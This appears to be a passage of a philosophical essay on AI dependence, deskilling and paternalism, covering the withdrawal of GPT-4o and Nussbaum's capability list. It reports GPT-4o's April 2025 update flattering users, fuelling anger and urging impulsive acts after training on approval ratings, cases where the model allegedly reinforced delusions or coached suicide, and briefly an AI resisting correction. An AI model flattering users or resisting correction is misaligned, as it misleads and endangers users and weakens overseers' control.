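In a controlled experiment on essay writing by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), people who relied on a language model had weaker brain connectivity while writing and remembered less of their own essays. They continued to underperform when they later had to write unaided. This later result is better evidence of a lost ability, because poor memory for an essay that a machine largely wrote doesn't show that the person has become a worse writer. Even so, they may have missed practice that the other participants had, rather than lost a skill they began with. That difference may matter little for a student, who still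 needs to learn to write, but for an experienced doctor the worry is that a skill she already has will deteriorate.

Research on satellite navigation provides longer-term evidence. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) found that people who had relied on it more over their lives had poorer spatial memory when navigating without it. This could be because people with a poor sense of direction use it more, but that explains the three-year follow-up less easily, in which greater use was linked to a steeper decline in spatial memory.

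Margondai and colleagues describe this evidence as "convergent rather than conclusive", which seems fair. They also discuss reasons for calm. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations had similar fears about the printing press and the calculator, but the predicted collapse in human ability did not happen. A century of memory research shows that people relearn a skill much faster than they first learnt it. A decline may therefore be reversible, and it does most harm to people who need the skill at once, such as pilots.

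Margondai and colleagues reply that AI differs from earlier tools. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the user to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can take over the deciding too. Companies also have commercial reasons to encourage heavy use, and a system that remembers its users can adapt to them. The first point is the strongest because it doesn't depend on a company's motives or a product's memory. It shows why the history of calculators is a weak guide to AI's effects, but it doesn't show that people will lose their judgment.

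Some designs seem to reduce the risk. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested interfaces that made people think before or while they saw an AI's recommendation, and found that people using them relied less on incorrect advice. Participants also found these interfaces more effortful and liked them less, so a developer guided by user preferences would drop the design that better protected users' judgment. The experiment covered only errors made during the sessions, and Margondai and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown that such a design prevents abilities from declining over months or years.

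### What young users say about themselves

People who depend on AI may notice its drawbacks. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. They classed 74 respondents as dependent because those respondents agreed with a statement saying so. The dependent users typically used a chatbot several times a day. They also typically agreed strongly that they used chatbots to improve their abilities, more so than the other users did.

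One participant, a programmer, felt their coding skills beginning to atrophy after they moved from writing code to reviewing it. A student who got better grades with AI admitted to learning less. Another participant felt the need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. But others said AI had helped them, including one who found it easier to be social and to communicate after getting feedback from a chatbot.

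The programmer may be mistaken about the decline, since the survey did not test anyone's skills. The programmer's account is still evidence that people sometimes see what they are giving up. On average, the 74 respondents disagreed with the items in existing questionnaires about AI dependence, such as feeling unable to bear losing access. Their own view of dependence had more to do with how often they used AI, the time it saved and the thinking they delegated. A questionnaire about craving or distress, like those in the companion trial, could therefore miss someone who calmly lets a chatbot make her decisions.

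### Navigation, diagnosis and moral judgment

Most drivers like satellite navigation, and it lets them reach more places than they could before, so it is a gain by either standard. A driver who has lost her sense of direction can ask a passer-by if her phone battery dies in a city, but a mountain guide in the same position could put people in danger. Drivers can also notice navigation errors easily, because they can see whether they have arrived. There is no case for making them practise with paper maps, though an app could offer a setting for those who want to.

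A doctor's diagnosis is harder, because patients pay for her loss of skill. Suppose a doctor who works alone finds 80 of every 100 growths. With AI she finds 90, but after a year of relying on it she finds only 70 when it is unavailable. If she has it for a share p of her patients, the number she finds per 100 growths is

90p + 70(1 − p) = 70 + 20p

Suppose a doctor found 80 of every 100 cases of a disease before she used an AI, and now finds 90 with it and 70 without it. She finds more than 80 overall whenever she has the AI for over half her patients. If she has it for nine in ten, she finds 88, so her patients as a group are better off even though she has become worse at finding the disease on her own. The patients she sees without the AI are worse off than before, and hospitals that cannot afford the software might have more such patients if they hire doctors who trained with it.

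The calculation also assumes that the AI will keep working as well as it does now. If an update made it worse, a doctor who could no longer find growths herself would be less likely to notice. Doctors therefore have a reason to maintain some unaided skill even where the AI is almost always available. Margondai and colleagues suggest regular practice without AI, and software that asks the clinician for a preliminary judgment before showing its own. These measures would restrict the doctor's freedom at work, but they would not be paternalistic, because they are for the patients' sake.

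Moral judgment is different because a person needs it to check the moral advice she gets. A driver can check her route against a street sign, and a laboratory can examine a suspicious growth, but someone who has asked a chatbot whether she treated her brother fairly has no comparable test. She can ask a friend or listen to her brother, but she still has to judge whether what they say is right. If her judgment has weakened through disuse, she will be worse at noticing bad advice. The participants who considered flattering advice objective had this difficulty after just one conversation.

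A good reply to worries about depending on AI is that people have always taken moral advice from parents, priests and friends. Sharma and colleagues deny that deference is itself a problem. A man with a bad temper may behave better if he consults a chatbot before answering his wife. If the advice is sound, his wife benefits and he may learn from it. Insisting that he rely on his own judgment would protect an ability he uses badly.

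The reply works for particular decisions, especially when people think about the advice before taking it. It is less convincing for someone who hands over moral judgment altogether, because she can't tell whether the adviser is still sound. Some moral acts also lose part of their point when someone else does the thinking. A sister who receives an apology usually wants her brother to understand what he did, and a chatbot can write him a good apology even if he doesn't. A hedonist will say this matters only if she finds out or he does it again. On an objective account of well-being that includes honest relationships, something is missing even if neither happens.

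Judging by dependence alone can also lead to the mistake Barnes warned about. In the Claude study, some of the most reliant users asked whether to shower or eat first, and one reported phrase was "my brain cannot hold structure alone". For someone who has never been able to plan a day, the chatbot may work like a wheelchair, because it lets her do more and takes away no ability she had. Another user may have planned her days well until she began asking the chatbot. Their conversations could look identical, so an observer would need to know what each could do before using it and what she can do now.

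Both would also be in trouble if the service stopped. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, users described collapsed support, meaning other help was absent, estranged or rejected. Helping these users find a second source of support would make them safer without taking the chatbot away. Cutting them off to make them self-reliant would be paternalistic, and it would remove an ability from the woman who could never plan alone instead of restoring one.

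### When the loss becomes a preference

Margondai and colleagues predict that dependence can end in what they call preference inversion, where people experience it as a preference and no longer as a deficit. Preference inversion requires that a person prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to a set standard, and discounts or denies the loss.

Most preferences for AI help would not qualify as inverted. A programmer who lets AI write her code but could still write it herself meets only the first condition. If she can no longer write it but knows this and thinks the trade worthwhile, her choice is what they call rational delegation. If she sincerely insists that she could go back to writing it herself whenever she liked, but she can't, her preference has inverted.

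The inverted preference is closer to Sen's cases than anything in the companion trial. Like the fox who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, the person stops caring about an ability she no longer has. But the grapes were out of reach from the start, while she lost the ability by using the AI. A system that satisfied her preference would also reinforce that loss.

The word "discounts" in the definition is a problem. A driver who says, "I can't read a map any more, and who cares?" gives the loss little weight. To count her as a rational delegator and not an inverted one, we have to think she is right not to care. We would be more worried if someone said the same about losing the ability to tell whether she had wronged a friend. The term therefore relies on a prior view about which abilities matter, as Nussbaum's distinction between giving up on the opera and giving up on political equality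 did. Requiring the person to be mistaken about what she can do would avoid this problem, but it would leave out people who clearly see a serious loss and don't care.

Preference inversion is still a prediction. The young adults who called themselves dependent do not establish it, because many of them noticed a loss and disliked it. But asking who was dependent could not have identified users whose preferences had inverted, because someone who denies her loss would probably answer no. Milton and colleagues would then have counted her among the 216 others.

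Margondai and colleagues do propose a test of another part of their theory, which is that ability holds up until a person has delegated a certain amount and then drops sharply. Researchers would compare similar groups with and without AI over a long period and regularly have both work unaided. If ability declined in a straight line, the theory would be wrong. Margondai and colleagues also warn against looking only at group averages, which can make sudden drops look like a steady decline. For example, if five people's scores each fell suddenly from 80 to 40, one each in months 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the group's average would fall by 8 points every two months.

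This test would show how ability falls, but not whether the person notices or minds. To test for preference inversion, researchers could randomly assign people either to use AI for a task or to keep doing it themselves. Every few months, they would ask each person how well she expected to do without AI and whether she wanted to use it in future, then have her do the task alone. If preference inversion is real, some people in the AI group should fall below the standard while still expecting to meet it and wanting to keep delegating. If their expectations fell along with their scores, they would be aware of the decline.

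The researchers could then show people their results and offer them training. If someone took the training and then chose to do part of the work herself, that would be good evidence that her earlier preference rested on a mistake or on a skill she had lost. Someone who saw her score and still preferred the AI would be making an informed choice, and for a skill like navigation, it would be hard to justify doing more than informing her. None of this would restrict participants' freedom much, since they could decline the training and go back to the AI.

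Researchers would have trouble setting a standard for moral judgment, since they can't mark a verdict about a family quarrel as they would a navigation test. They could instead test what goes into the verdict. For example, they could ask a person to describe one of her own quarrels from the other side, as fairly as she can and without help, and then ask the other party whether the description is recognisable. If a year of flattering advice weakens people's judgment, they should get worse at this, and they could fail without ever having felt unsure of themselves.

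## The withdrawal of GPT-4o: protecting options without dictating choices

People who depend on an AI system can usually decide for themselves whether to keep using it. In February 2026 OpenAI took that decision away from users of GPT-4o, many of whom regarded the model as a friend, by withdrawing it. GPT-4o was released on 13 May 2024 and, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. Doctors had linked it to psychotic delusions in some users, while other users said it had kept them alive. A capability standard seems likely to help in such a case because it protects what people are able to do and leaves the choice to them.

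### An update that its users liked

The trouble began with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 and started to reverse on 28 April. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, reports that one user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people who had ever lived. The chatbot replied that they might be closer to that than they realised.

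OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to flatter users. Training rewards a model based on several signals at once, such as whether its answers are correct, safe and liked. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

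No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The company gave a small number of users the new version in an A/B test and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and those users liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users, and later called this "the wrong call". Judged by users' preferences, the new version should have been released, and the only warning came from people who were judging how the model behaved.

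Reversing the update hardly limited users' freedom, since they had had less than a week to get used to it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. Measuring long-term satisfaction would catch flattery that people tire of but could miss flattery that they come to rely on. The Journal reports that the version OpenAI restored was still sycophantic.

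### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. There was no transition period, and accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5 (Willison, 2025). Users protested within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again by default, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever withdrew it. TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model* quotes his admission that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of its qualities mattered to people, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways".

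The restored option was narrower than the old one. In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models partway through a conversation that turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had picked. In late October Altman said on a livestream that GPT-4o harmed some users, but that paying adults would keep it, at least for now.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users fifteen days' notice. It said that newer models had better personalities and stronger support for creative work, that users could adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that business and education customers kept it until 3 April inside custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that customers set up for particular tasks. Organisations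 that needed to move their workflows therefore had seven weeks longer than individuals who were attached to the model.

The retirement affected a small minority, 0.1 percent of users, though the Journal points out that this could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. The percentage is a poor measure of how many people valued the model, because only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice.

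According to the Journal's sources, officials also said in internal meetings that the company found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer alternatives. Whether the retirement was paternalistic depends on its motive. Dropping a product because few people use it is not paternalistic, and neither is protecting third parties or avoiding lawsuits. A California judge had just consolidated 13 cases against OpenAI involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breakdowns. In at least one case, the user had killed someone else. But taking the model away from unwilling adults for their own protection is paternalistic, and if the sources are right, that was part of the motive.

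### What attached users said they lost

Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt in April. He credits it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in Cambridge, said that her AI persona, Jayce, had made her more confident and more alive. She feared that removing the model could lead some users to kill themselves. In one of the lawsuits, a mother alleges that the same model coached her son towards suicide.

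These accounts can all be true, since a model that mirrors and encourages people may steady one user and strengthen another's delusion. But neither testimonies nor lawsuits show how often each happens. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. Since GPT-4o was most users' default model for more than a year, it would probably appear in most cases even if it were no worse than other models.

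Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user said that GPT-4o had been a partner in their creative business and that losing it without notice was a huge blow. Another had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

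Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort them. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could give two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 36.7% |
| The way it talked and the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
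| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No adequate replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25.2% |
| Help with work or study, and a shared history | 11.4% |

The sorting is approximate. Wu has so far checked only the sorting of reasons, using 200 posts and one human coder, who agreed fairly well with the models on most categories. Both samples also include only people who cared enough to post, and Wu's 6,270 accounts averaged about ten posts each.

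The posts contain two complaints that call for different answers, grief over a lost companion and objection to a company making the choice for its users. Lai found that among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 percent also mentioned rights or consent, compared with about 15 percent of the rest. Expressions of grief were no more common in those 31 posts. The sample is tiny, and a person who writes "forced" is already close to talking about rights. But Wu's much larger collection also contains many posts in which users object to the company's conduct without mentioning a relationship.

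*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, suggests that theories of attachment could explain the protest as a grief reaction and not a rational assessment of lost capability. That contrast is too sharp, because the owner of the creative business did lose a way of working, and grief is also evidence that someone valued what is gone. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* records a remark from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that may matter most to a capability theorist, that many people's emotional needs are now so intense that "no living person can bear them". If that is true of someone, she lacks the human alternative that would make her use of GPT-4o a free choice.

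### Nussbaum's rule and its exceptions

Nussbaum thinks governments should secure capabilities and leave adults free not to use them. Here that would mean making sure people can have friends and get help in a crisis, while letting them spend their evenings with a chatbot.

She allows exceptions. Children may have to go to school whether or not they want to, because they need an education to have real choices as adults. A government may regulate food and medicines instead of merely informing people, since few people could investigate every product themselves. It also has to treat citizens with dignity, not merely offer them dignity as an option. In general, the more a functioning matters for keeping a person's other capabilities, the stronger the case for promoting it directly, within the limits set by respect for that person's choices.

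The exception for children supports keeping a model like GPT-4o from them, and OpenAI now uses software to estimate which users are under 18. The exception for health is harder to apply. A user can't tell from her own conversations how likely a model is to reinforce a delusion, just as a patient can't judge a drug by looking at the pill. This supports testing models for safety before release and withdrawing those that fail. But a drug regulator normally knows from trials roughly how many patients a medicine helps and harms, and nobody has comparable figures for GPT-4o.

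Nussbaum's rule is also addressed to governments, whereas a company may stop selling any product it likes. A baker who closes her shop doesn't wrong her customers, who can buy bread elsewhere. GPT-4o's users couldn't get the model elsewhere because only OpenAI had it, a situation Lai calls "platform-bound companionship". OpenAI therefore had the power to remove an option completely, which Nussbaum wanted to limit in governments, though having that power doesn't give OpenAI a government's duties.

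### Is the rule still paternalistic?

*Capability Paternalism* (Claassen, 2014) argues that a capability approach prescribes paternalist action to the extent that it requires governments to promote particular functionings and not just the corresponding capabilities. Capability theorists say they rarely call for this, but Claassen draws on Nussbaum's statements about her exceptions to identify five categories in which a capability theory more or less has to promote functionings.

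GPT-4o shows why exceptions must be limited. A company could present almost any restriction on a chatbot that people confide in as protecting their mental health. If the health exception has no limits, the company can invoke it whenever it dislikes how people use a product, and the rule protects nobody. To limit it, someone has to specify how serious a harm must be and how strong the evidence for it must be.

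Carter (2014), in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, finds a problem in the foundations of the approach. A theorist who wants to avoid paternalism will emphasise capabilities over functionings. But if freedom to do something matters only because of what people then do, valuing the freedom for itself looks like fetishism, as when a miser values money he will never spend. This gives the theorist a reason to emphasise functionings instead. Carter examines three accounts of how capabilities and functionings are related, each paternalist to a different degree, and argues that capability theorists move between them.

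Offering people options can be paternalistic, because somebody has to decide which options are worth securing. A government that pays for social clubs because friendship is valuable, and not for chatbots, has decided for its citizens which is the better way to spend an evening. Carter proposes a fourth account, on which freedom also has a value that doesn't depend on what the options are, and argues that only this would remove every trace of paternalism from the capabilities approach. One person protesting the withdrawal of GPT-4o wrote, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel." Carter's account gives the protesters a strong argument, because it implies that they lost something when they could no longer choose GPT-4o, even if none of them should have been using it.

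Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, defends freedom's place in the capability approach. Elsewhere Begon suggests that capabilities are opportunities to control some part of one's life, not to perform particular valuable activities. Here, the relevant capability is control over how one finds company and support, which a woman could exercise by seeing very few people. Switching her to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation would reduce that control, even if the second model gave better advice.

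### Keep it, remove it, or keep it with a way out

| Course | Who would favour it | Cost in users' freedom | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep GPT-4o as it was | Anyone who counts only users' current preferences | None | It ignores wants that the model helped to create, and the people it harmed |
| Remove it | Anyone who judges only by health and relationships and thinks the harm outweighs the help | Everyone loses the option, including people it helped | Nobody has measured the harm against the help |
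| Keep it for adults, and make alternatives and exit real | Nussbaum, on her general rule | Small, if warnings and limits are clear | It may fail people who are too ill to use a warning or an exit |

The third course fits the evidence best, though it requires more than keeping the old model available. Lai recommends "end-of-life" pathways such as archives, optional access to the old model, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. For someone like Estrella, a real alternative would also include a person he can reach at night. OpenAI provided controls for warmth and enthusiasm, which are a partial substitute.

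The capability approach does not oblige a company to run an old model for ever, since this takes staff and computing power that could serve other users. But it does give the company a reason to wait until most of those affected have somewhere else to go. Fifteen days is short for that, particularly after OpenAI promised plenty of notice. OpenAI offers organisations longer transitions, letting them turn on some older models for a limited period while they adapt (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*).

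The best argument for removal is that people in a psychotic episode may take a warning as further proof of a conspiracy. Nussbaum's exception for health plausibly covers them, but it doesn't justify removing the model for everyone if a narrower measure would protect them. The switching that OpenAI introduced in September 2025 was narrower, since it affected only sensitive conversations, but users still disliked it. Wu counted 5,746 posts that opposed interventions of this kind, about half as many as asked for continued access to the model. A company could meet some of that objection by telling users when and why it switches models, and by letting them say in advance, while calm, what they would want it to do if they seemed to be in crisis.

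### When using an option removes the others

The rule assumes that a person who doesn't use a capability still has it. Someone who fasts today can eat tomorrow. Companionship may not work like that, because friends stop calling someone who doesn't keep in touch.

Suppose a woman can spend her evenings with friends or with GPT-4o. If she chooses GPT-4o every night for a year, her friends drift away, and from the second year on she has only the chatbot. One way to compare policies is to add up the options she has each year over five years.

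- If nobody intervenes, she has two options in the first year and one in each of the next four: 2 + 4 × 1 = 6.
- If the company removes GPT-4o at the start, she has her friends throughout: 5 × 1 = 5.
- If she keeps both, perhaps because the chatbot encourages her to see people, the total is 5 × 2 = 10.

By this count, removing the model is the worst policy, even though it preserves her friendships. But the count treats being left with friends and being left with a chatbot as equally good. If an evening with friends counts for 2 and the chatbot for 1, the totals become 7, 10 and 15, and removal beats doing nothing. The comparison depends on how the options are ranked, and Carter's fourth account avoids ranking them. On that account, going from two options to one is a loss, but it doesn't matter which one she kept. An entirely non-paternalistic theory therefore can't explain what is worrying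 about her slide into isolation.

If the company removes the chatbot in the second year, after her friends have gone, she has neither until she makes new friends. A measure that protects a new user can therefore leave an attached one worse off than before. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that attachment makes users resist changes to a model, so regulators have less chance to control its behaviour as attachment spreads. The example gives a second reason to act early, because late removal also does more harm to users. OpenAI could undo the April update in a day without hurting anyone. By February, according to Fortune (2026), a clinical psychologist expected some users to experience something like bereavement.

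It isn't clear how often the slide happens. The month-long companion trial detected no loss of social contact, and the ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks saw more of other people, so at least some of what AI crowds out can probably come back. This is a reason to look for signs of isolation in particular users before restricting everyone. A user who fears the slide could also, for example, set herself a weekly limit that she can raise only after a three-day wait. The limit would sometimes stop her when she wants to continue, but she would have consented to it.

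### Guidance that users ask for

Two papers from 2026 use this kind of consent to answer the problem of paternalism. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI systems should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They warn that these systems can become paternalistic if they hide their beliefs about the good life, push users towards a narrow set of values and call this benevolent. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help her act on her own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals or enforces them. Some people may want a system that only follows instructions, and others must be free to choose one that supports their long-term development. By this test, a company that retires a model to protect adults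 who do not want that protection is practising technocratic imposition.

From August 2025, GPT-4o's users picked the model from a menu, so in one sense they had consented to its influence. But they could not easily see how far training on approval had shaped its warmth. Users can make an informed choice between systems only if the company says what it trained each one to do.

In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ask for that disclosure. Their main proposal is that each provider should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that it trains and tests for long-term wellbeing. The user also picks a role for the system. A "concierge" does what she asks, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with her, and a "coach" challenges her. When the system disagrees, it gives a short reason based on her stated goals, and she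 can overrule it or change the mode.

They illustrate the need with someone who keeps asking whether a silent love interest is just busy. Each reassuring answer is fine alone, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation. To train a system to notice this pattern, a developer could score single answers for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping a person live with uncertainty. It could also train a second model to predict how a conversation will turn out. The most expensive option is to follow up with people and favour conversations that left them with clearer views or fewer regrets.

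Regret is a risky target, as Bob's approval of the conspiracy videos was, because someone who has adapted to a flattering companion may regret nothing. Anderson and colleagues also suggest standard questionnaires, including one on life satisfaction, but adaptation can affect those answers too. Some outcomes on their list are firmer, such as progress towards a person's goals and better relationships. If a woman says in January that she wants to see her sister more often, the developer can ask in June whether she has.

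Anderson and colleagues concede that an opt-in mode doesn't remove all paternalism, since defaults and labels still steer people, and they want auditors to examine these too. An opt-in mode may also do too little, because the people whose wants have narrowed most may be the least likely to choose a coach. Their comparison of a good adviser to a parent who refuses a child sweets is unfortunate. A protester whom Lai quotes likened OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" yanking the plate away, and Nussbaum makes children an exception because they can't yet choose for themselves. The mentor and the therapist, whom Anderson and colleagues also mention, are better models, since an adult can stop seeing either.

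### Rules that developers write for their models

Developers have begun to put similar ideas into the documents that govern their models' behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to flatter people or foster reliance on itself that is not in their real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, the model can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other support in her life. The document also treats moralising and paternalism as disrespectful.

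OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Within limits that OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value, and an instruction is normally the best evidence of that.

Suppose Lampret asked each company's model to take over as Jayce. Under OpenAI's rules, the model would start from her request, and agency and care would give it reasons to respond if she seemed to be withdrawing from other people. Under Anthropic's rules, it would start from whether she would endorse the reliance on reflection. In an ordinary case both models would probably play Jayce and take an interest in her friends. They would differ when someone clearly asks for a dependence that harms her. Anthropic's test looks more protective there, but a person whose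 outlook has already narrowed may endorse the dependence however long she reflects. The constitution partly allows for this by letting Claude infer that dependence isn't in someone's interest. That protects such a person better, but it also gives the model more power to decide what is good for her.

It is uncertain how far such documents bind a company. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but the company released the flattering update because no release test measured sycophancy. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when users in trials liked the model, which gives the rule against sycophancy some force. Both documents also concern what a model does in conversation, whereas GPT-4o's users were objecting to managers' decision to withdraw the model.

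### Who decides, and how a user can object

OpenAI made that decision alone. It has a council of outside experts on wellbeing and says it consulted them on how to support attached users, but it chose the members itself. Users had no formal way to object, so they posted online, flooded a livestream with questions and started petitions that gathered more than 20,000 signatures. OpenAI restored the model within days in August but did not restore it in February, when far fewer people were using it.

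Researchers who study these protests disagree about how much weight they deserve. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites one who warns that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment itself a safety problem. This is a good reason not to measure how much good the model did by the number of protesters, but it doesn't justify ignoring them. If it did, no attached user's objection could ever count, and disabled people who say their lives are good are often dismissed in the same way. In 3,563 of the posts that Wu studied, users objected to being portrayed as addicted, deluded or fake. Meanwhile, a member of OpenAI's technical staff had posted that they hoped GPT-4o "dies soon".

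Among the protesters' posts that made a specific demand, 46 percent asked the company to explain its decisions, respond to users and take responsibility, while 42 percent asked for GPT-4o itself. About 1 percent wanted compensation or another remedy for their losses. OpenAI could easily have met much of the first demand. If the Journal's sources are right, its announcement left out the safety reason for the retirement, so users couldn't contest the evidence behind it.

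A fairer procedure would have the company publish its reasons and evidence before it sets a withdrawal date, and then submit them to a panel it did not appoint. The panel could hear from attached users, families who blame the model for a death, and clinicians who have treated both kinds of user. This is close to the deliberation that Khader recommends to aid workers. Laukkonen and colleagues also argue for many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one, with audits and ways to resolve disputes. They want systems to work with one another too, which would make it easier for a user to leave. A panel would be slow, so a company would still need the power to suspend a dangerous model at once and hear objections afterwards.

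Researchers should also find out what happened to the people who lost GPT-4o. Many will have got used to its successors by now. Their contentment would not prove that the retirement was right, just as their contentment with GPT-4o did not prove that it was good for them. Researchers would learn more by asking whether these people now have somebody to call on a bad night.

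## Lists of basic capabilities as a floor for AI to secure

An AI developer could try to make sure that everyone has enough of what matters most, such as somebody to call on a bad night, rather than maximize people's satisfaction. The developer would have to decide what matters and how much is enough. Two recent proposals for AI use Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities to decide what matters, and treat a minimum level of each as a floor.

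### Ten capabilities, each with a threshold

Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, derives the list by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires. A person must be able to have or exercise:

1. Life: to live to a normal age.
2. Bodily health: to be well, with enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: to move about freely, be safe from assault, and make her own sexual and reproductive choices.
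4. Senses, imagination and thought: to use an educated mind, with freedom of expression and worship.
5. Emotions: to love, grieve and be angry without fear stunting her emotional development.
6. Practical reason: to form her own idea of a good life and plan for it critically.
7. Affiliation: to live with others, imagine their situation, and have them treat her as an equal.
8. Other species: to live in relation to animals, plants and nature.
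9. Play: to laugh and enjoy leisure.
10. Control over her environment: to take part in politics, own property, and seek work on equal terms.

Nussbaum sets a threshold for each of the ten capabilities, below which a person has too little, and thinks a decent state must bring every citizen above all ten. A large amount of one capability cannot make up for too little of another, and neither can money. If a state suppresses a woman's religion, she has a claim against it even if she is healthy, well fed and secure.

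Poverty can make it impossible to secure every basic capability at once. Some poor parents in India keep a child out of school because the family needs the child's wages. Nussbaum asks how the state could remove this dilemma, rather than which trade-off is best, because either choice wrongs someone. Kerala removed it with flexible school hours and a midday meal worth more than the lost wages.

Practical reason and affiliation affect all the other capabilities on Nussbaum's list. She thinks people who are well nourished but have no say in planning their diet are being cared for like infants. An AI system that managed a man's meals, money and diary perfectly while he lost the ability to plan would therefore fail him even on nutrition.

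Nussbaum also adopts Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit's idea that people must be able to count on having a capability in future. Vasanti, the woman who left her violent husband, first depended on a loan from her brothers, which they could have called in at any time. Her later loan from SEWA was secure as long as she worked regularly. Feeling secure is not enough, since a government could trick people into feeling safe. By this test, the support people relied on from GPT-4o in a crisis was never secure, however safe they felt.

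### Why Sen refused a fixed list

Sen often names capabilities that matter, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. But Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, objects to a complete and permanent list, because the choice of capabilities and their weights depends on what people will use the list for. He also argues that citizens should settle such questions by public discussion, which a list drawn up by theorists would pre-empt. Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, compares making a "fixed and final" list for every purpose to building a mausoleum.

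Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, replies that the list is open to revision and that each nation should fill in the details. But a theory of justice needs some content, because "more freedom" is not a usable goal when a landowner's freedom to keep his estate limits the freedom of the landless. Nor can we identify the important freedoms by how strongly people want them. Some motorcyclists would pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. Similarly, some users might pay more for a flattering companion than for the ability to judge their own quarrels.

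Sen's objection has more force when the list is built into an AI system. Courts and legislatures can reinterpret a constitution, but an autonomous AI system might resist correction. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that specifying values is dangerous when the specification is closed to revision. A system that defended an early version of Nussbaum's list against change would have treated her later emphasis on women's property rights as an error.

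Sen also points out that capabilities measure people's opportunities but not how fairly they get them. Given equal care, women tend to live longer than men, so someone who cared only about giving everyone an equal capability to live long could argue for giving men more medical attention. An AI system with a floor of 80 years of life might also favor men, because more of them would fall short. Developers who use a list need separate rules about fair treatment.

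### A formal test for one person

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the list into a mathematical model of how an AI system affects a person. Her resources, her own characteristics and her society together determine which lives are open to her. Call the set of these lives Q. For each life *b*, the function *r* gives her level of each basic capability, and θ contains the thresholds. Her real freedom is the part of Q that clears every threshold:

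Q* = { b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ }

The inequality must hold for each capability separately, which builds in Nussbaum's ban on trade-offs.

London and Heidari set two conditions that any permissible interaction must meet. The floor condition is that Q* must not become empty, so that at least one life with enough of everything remains open to her. The life-plan condition protects what she values on reflection rather than her passing preferences. For each of the best lives open to her by those values, she must still have one at least as good afterwards.

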